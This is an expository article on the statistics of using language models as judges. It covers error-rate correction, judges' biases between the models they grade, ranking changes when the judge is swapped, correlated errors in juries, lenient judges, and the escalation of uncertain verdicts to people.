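Say the judge has read 10,000 posts, and people have labelled 100 allowed and 100 violating ones. The 95% margin of error is then 4.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 6% to 15%. If the sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the margin would be 0.8 points. Almost all the added uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, because allowed posts are so common that a small change in the share the judge flags greatly changes the total number flagged. Labelling 160 allowed posts and 40 violating ones would reduce the margin to 3.8 points. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to split the rest.

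If people labelled 200 random posts and ignored the judge, the margin would be 4.3 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add little in this example. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the judge to improve on the human labels alone, even in the most favourable case, where half of the items are bad. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

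### When the correction fails

The correction divides by $J$, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell good items from bad. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, $J$ is 0.10, and an error of one point in the specificity can move the estimate by almost ten points. The formula can also give an impossible result, such as a violation share of −1.2% if the judge in the example flagged only 4% of posts. This is a risk in moderation, where violations are often rarer than the judge's false alarms.

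The judge must have the same error rates on the sample as on the rest of the posts, though the share of violations can differ. This assumption can fail in a comparison of two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to the same biology questions. Its $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Fiedler found that when error rates differ like this, applying the rates measured on one model's answers to both models could reverse the result of the comparison, with a confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero.

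Correcting one chatbot's score with error rates measured on another can make a comparison worse. Suppose chatbot 1 answers 60% of questions correctly and chatbot 2 answers 65%. The judge accepts 90% of chatbot 1's correct answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones. It is biased against chatbot 2's style, so it accepts only 80% of that chatbot's correct answers and rejects 90% of its wrong ones. The judge therefore passes 62% of chatbot 1's answers and 55.5% of chatbot 2's. Correcting both figures with chatbot 1's rates gives 60% and 51%, so chatbot 2, the better one, appears 9 points worse instead of 6.5.

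Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model before sharing any labels, but warns that similar values don't guarantee a fair comparison. In the example, $J$ is 0.70 for both chatbots.

Wrong labels also distort the correction. If people have marked some faulty code as correct, as in the code benchmarks that Farrag checked, a judge that detects the faults appears to have a lower specificity or sensitivity than it does. Even a perfect correction changes only the total, so the platform still doesn't know which of its flags are mistakes.

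### What happens when the judge changes

AI developers often use judges to rank models, and the ranking can depend on which judge they pick. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, took 4,000 comparisons of answers by nine chatbots from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Five judges compared each pair in both orders, and if a judge's two verdicts disagreed, the result counted as a tie.

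| Judge | Kappa with the votes | Pairs of chatbots ranked the other way round (of 36) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 0.17 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 4 | 0.78 |

Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and falls by 2/36 for each pair in the opposite order.

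Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that the judges would disagree with voters on single comparisons but still produce similar rankings, with a median tau above 0.8. The median was 0.67. Haiku and Flash-Lite fit the prediction, since their rankings were nearly right despite low kappas. Luna's ranking was nearly unrelated to the voters', partly because it strongly favoured Anthropic's chatbots.

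In the table, Haiku's judgments agree more closely with the site's user votes than those of the larger Opus do. Voters may sometimes prefer the worse answer, so this doesn't show that Haiku is the better judge.

Collecting more verdicts helps only if the judge already tends to give the right verdict. The voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of chatbots. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked that favourite in 22 of these pairs with 25 verdicts each. Luna did not reliably pick it in 16 of the pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts.

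Without human votes, a natural precaution is to repeat the comparison with a judge from another company. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on 7. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions that Haiku shared, 7 of 8 were right, but the other 15 pairs had no answer. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite caught no errors, because each was right on 22 pairs and they made the same mistake on the last one. Someone without the votes couldn't tell which of these two cases applied.

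Other studies found smaller effects. Ayyagari reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet ranked 18% to 29% of the model pairs on one benchmark in opposite orders but roughly agreed on which models were strong. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), all judges except the weakest put the same model first on one of the two benchmarks, though rankings on the other were less stable. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), replacing GPT-5.4-mini with the larger GPT-5.6 Sol as judge changed the models' scores more than their order in the main ranking.

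A newer or larger judge isn't always better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax models on four datasets. Only the upgrade from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B had a clear benefit, and only on two of the datasets. It raised accuracy on one difficult dataset from 46% to 62%. On another dataset, the 32B model was right on 77% of items and the 1.7B model on 78%. No judge was best on every dataset, so a team that changes its judge should rerun its old comparisons before drawing conclusions from the new scores.

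### Why juries help less than expected

A jury is a group of judges that decides by majority vote. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.942$$

That raises accuracy from 80% to 94.2%. But judges tend to find the same items hard. Yang and colleagues account for this with a beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own probability $q$ that a judge gets it right. These probabilities vary around the judges' average accuracy $p$:

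$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

The error correlation $\rho$ controls how much $q$ varies between items. When $\rho$ is near 0, every item has a $q$ close to 0.8 and the jurors are almost independent. When $\rho$ is near 1, $q$ is almost always close to 0 or 1, so the jurors are right or wrong together. At $\rho = 0.5$, five jurors that are each right 80% of the time reach a majority accuracy of only 82.1%. All five are wrong on 5.9% of items, compared with 0.03% if they were independent.

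Measured correlations can be even higher. Yang and colleagues formed juries by asking one model the same question several times. On the difficult dataset, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. A single verdict from Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority vote of five was right 48.2% of the time. The beta-binomial model typically predicted the juries' accuracy to within a percentage point, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 points.

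Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, combined nine models from seven families. They had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli expresses the jury's worth as a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

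Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the jury was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

A jury of all nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On a second set, the jury was right on 77.7% and the best judge on 84.2%, because the weaker judges outvoted it. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about. A jury can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best and might otherwise pick a weak one, such as Luna.

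### Judges that accept almost everything

A majority vote is a particularly poor remedy when most judges lean the same way. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 LLMs wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils, and each LLM then judged all of the feedback. Experts at the National University of Singapore spent about 200 hours checking the feedback from six of the models and found that roughly 7.5% of it was invalid, for instance because it suggested a wrong fix or described code that the pupil hadn't written.

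Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts 91% of the time and have a kappa of 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less lenient on this task.

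A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four judges reject it. The veto caught 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers chose the threshold of four using the experts' labels, so a team that wants to use a veto has to label some data first. No voting rule could have caught all the invalid feedback, because the 14 judges unanimously accepted about a quarter of it.

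The researchers mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The veto looks much better on this measure, with an error of at most 2.8 percentage points for any of the six models. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 points, and a simple majority by up to 14.8, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired verdicts that their software couldn't read.

The veto estimates the share of valid feedback well here partly because its mistakes mostly cancel out. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 would be invalid, and the veto would accept 52 of those and reject about 42 of the 925 valid ones. Its estimate of the valid share would therefore be 93.5%, close to the true 92.5%. But if a teacher used it to filter feedback for pupils, nearly two-thirds of the feedback it rejected would be valid, and most of the invalid feedback would still reach the pupils.

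The second remedy extends the rate correction to many judges at once. If a share $g_i$ of model $i$'s feedback is valid, judge $j$ should accept a share

$$P_{ij} = g_i\,v_j^+ + (1-g_i)(1-v_j^-)$$

where $v_j^+$ is the share of valid feedback that the judge accepts and $v_j^-$ the share of invalid feedback that it rejects. With 14 models and 14 judges, there are 196 observed acceptance rates and 42 unknowns. A regression looks for the values that fit best while staying close to the experts' results for the models they have checked.

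Without any expert labels, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 points, because lenient judges and good feedback produce the same high acceptance rates. Labels for one model made the regression about as accurate as the veto, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points. Comparing this with the veto's 2.8 points slightly favours the regression, because the 1.2 is an average over tests that each used the one labelled model, out of six, left out of the fit, while the 2.8 is the largest of six errors. The regression also assumes that a judge is equally strict with every model, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test.

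### Passing uncertain cases on

Correcting the totals doesn't fix individual errors, such as a post wrongly removed by a judge. The usual safeguard for single verdicts is escalation, in which the judge decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a second judge or a person. Kohli describes Trust or Escalate, a method by Jung and colleagues that uses a single model's confidence to decide what people should review and guarantees a chosen level of reliability. Such a guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones used to set the confidence cut-off.

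Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts (invented figures):

| Confidence | Verdicts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 700 | 21 |
| Below 0.9 | 300 | 90 |

If people judge the 300 uncertain cases correctly, the number of errors falls from 111 to 21. A second judge is cheaper, but if it decides those cases alone and gets 80% of them right, it makes 60 errors, for a total of 81. A team could also send a case to a person only when the two judges disagree. But if the second judge repeats 50 of the first one's 90 mistakes on these cases, those 50 will look confirmed. The second judge should at least work in a fresh context, without seeing the first verdict.

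Escalation can't catch the 21 confident errors, and good calibration doesn't solve this. If a judge is well calibrated, 80% of the verdicts it gives a probability of 0.8 are right, for example, but that is an average over ordinary items. Lukassen and colleagues found that well-calibrated typed decision models could still be strongly biased, and that an emotional tone often reversed even their very confident verdicts. A moderation judge with this weakness could give wrong verdicts with high confidence on a whole class of angry but harmless posts.

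Agreement between judges also misses errors they share. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of these answers were right. If a person reviewed the other 681 items, the 29 errors among the unanimous answers would remain. Han and Kim cite an analysis in which, when twelve judges unanimously preferred one chatbot answer, the user agreed only 60.6% of the time, though a single user's vote is a noisy standard.

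Giving judges more information, such as the correct solution, can sometimes fix errors that adding more judges can't. On 13 of the physics questions, all five LLMs gave full marks to an answer that the human markers had given zero, typically a plausible number with the right units and the wrong value. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied the correct solution, only 2 such cases remained. However, cases where all five gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks rose from 9 to 12, because the LLMs rejected sensible estimates and differently worded explanations that didn't match the solution.

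To find out how many confident verdicts are wrong, people have to check a random sample of them. In the example with 700 confident verdicts, a sample of 100 would contain about three errors. If a sample of that size contains none, the true error rate is probably below 3%. The rate correction also requires these human labels. If a team labels only the escalated cases, it will measure the judge's error rates on the hardest items, and the corrected total will be wrong.
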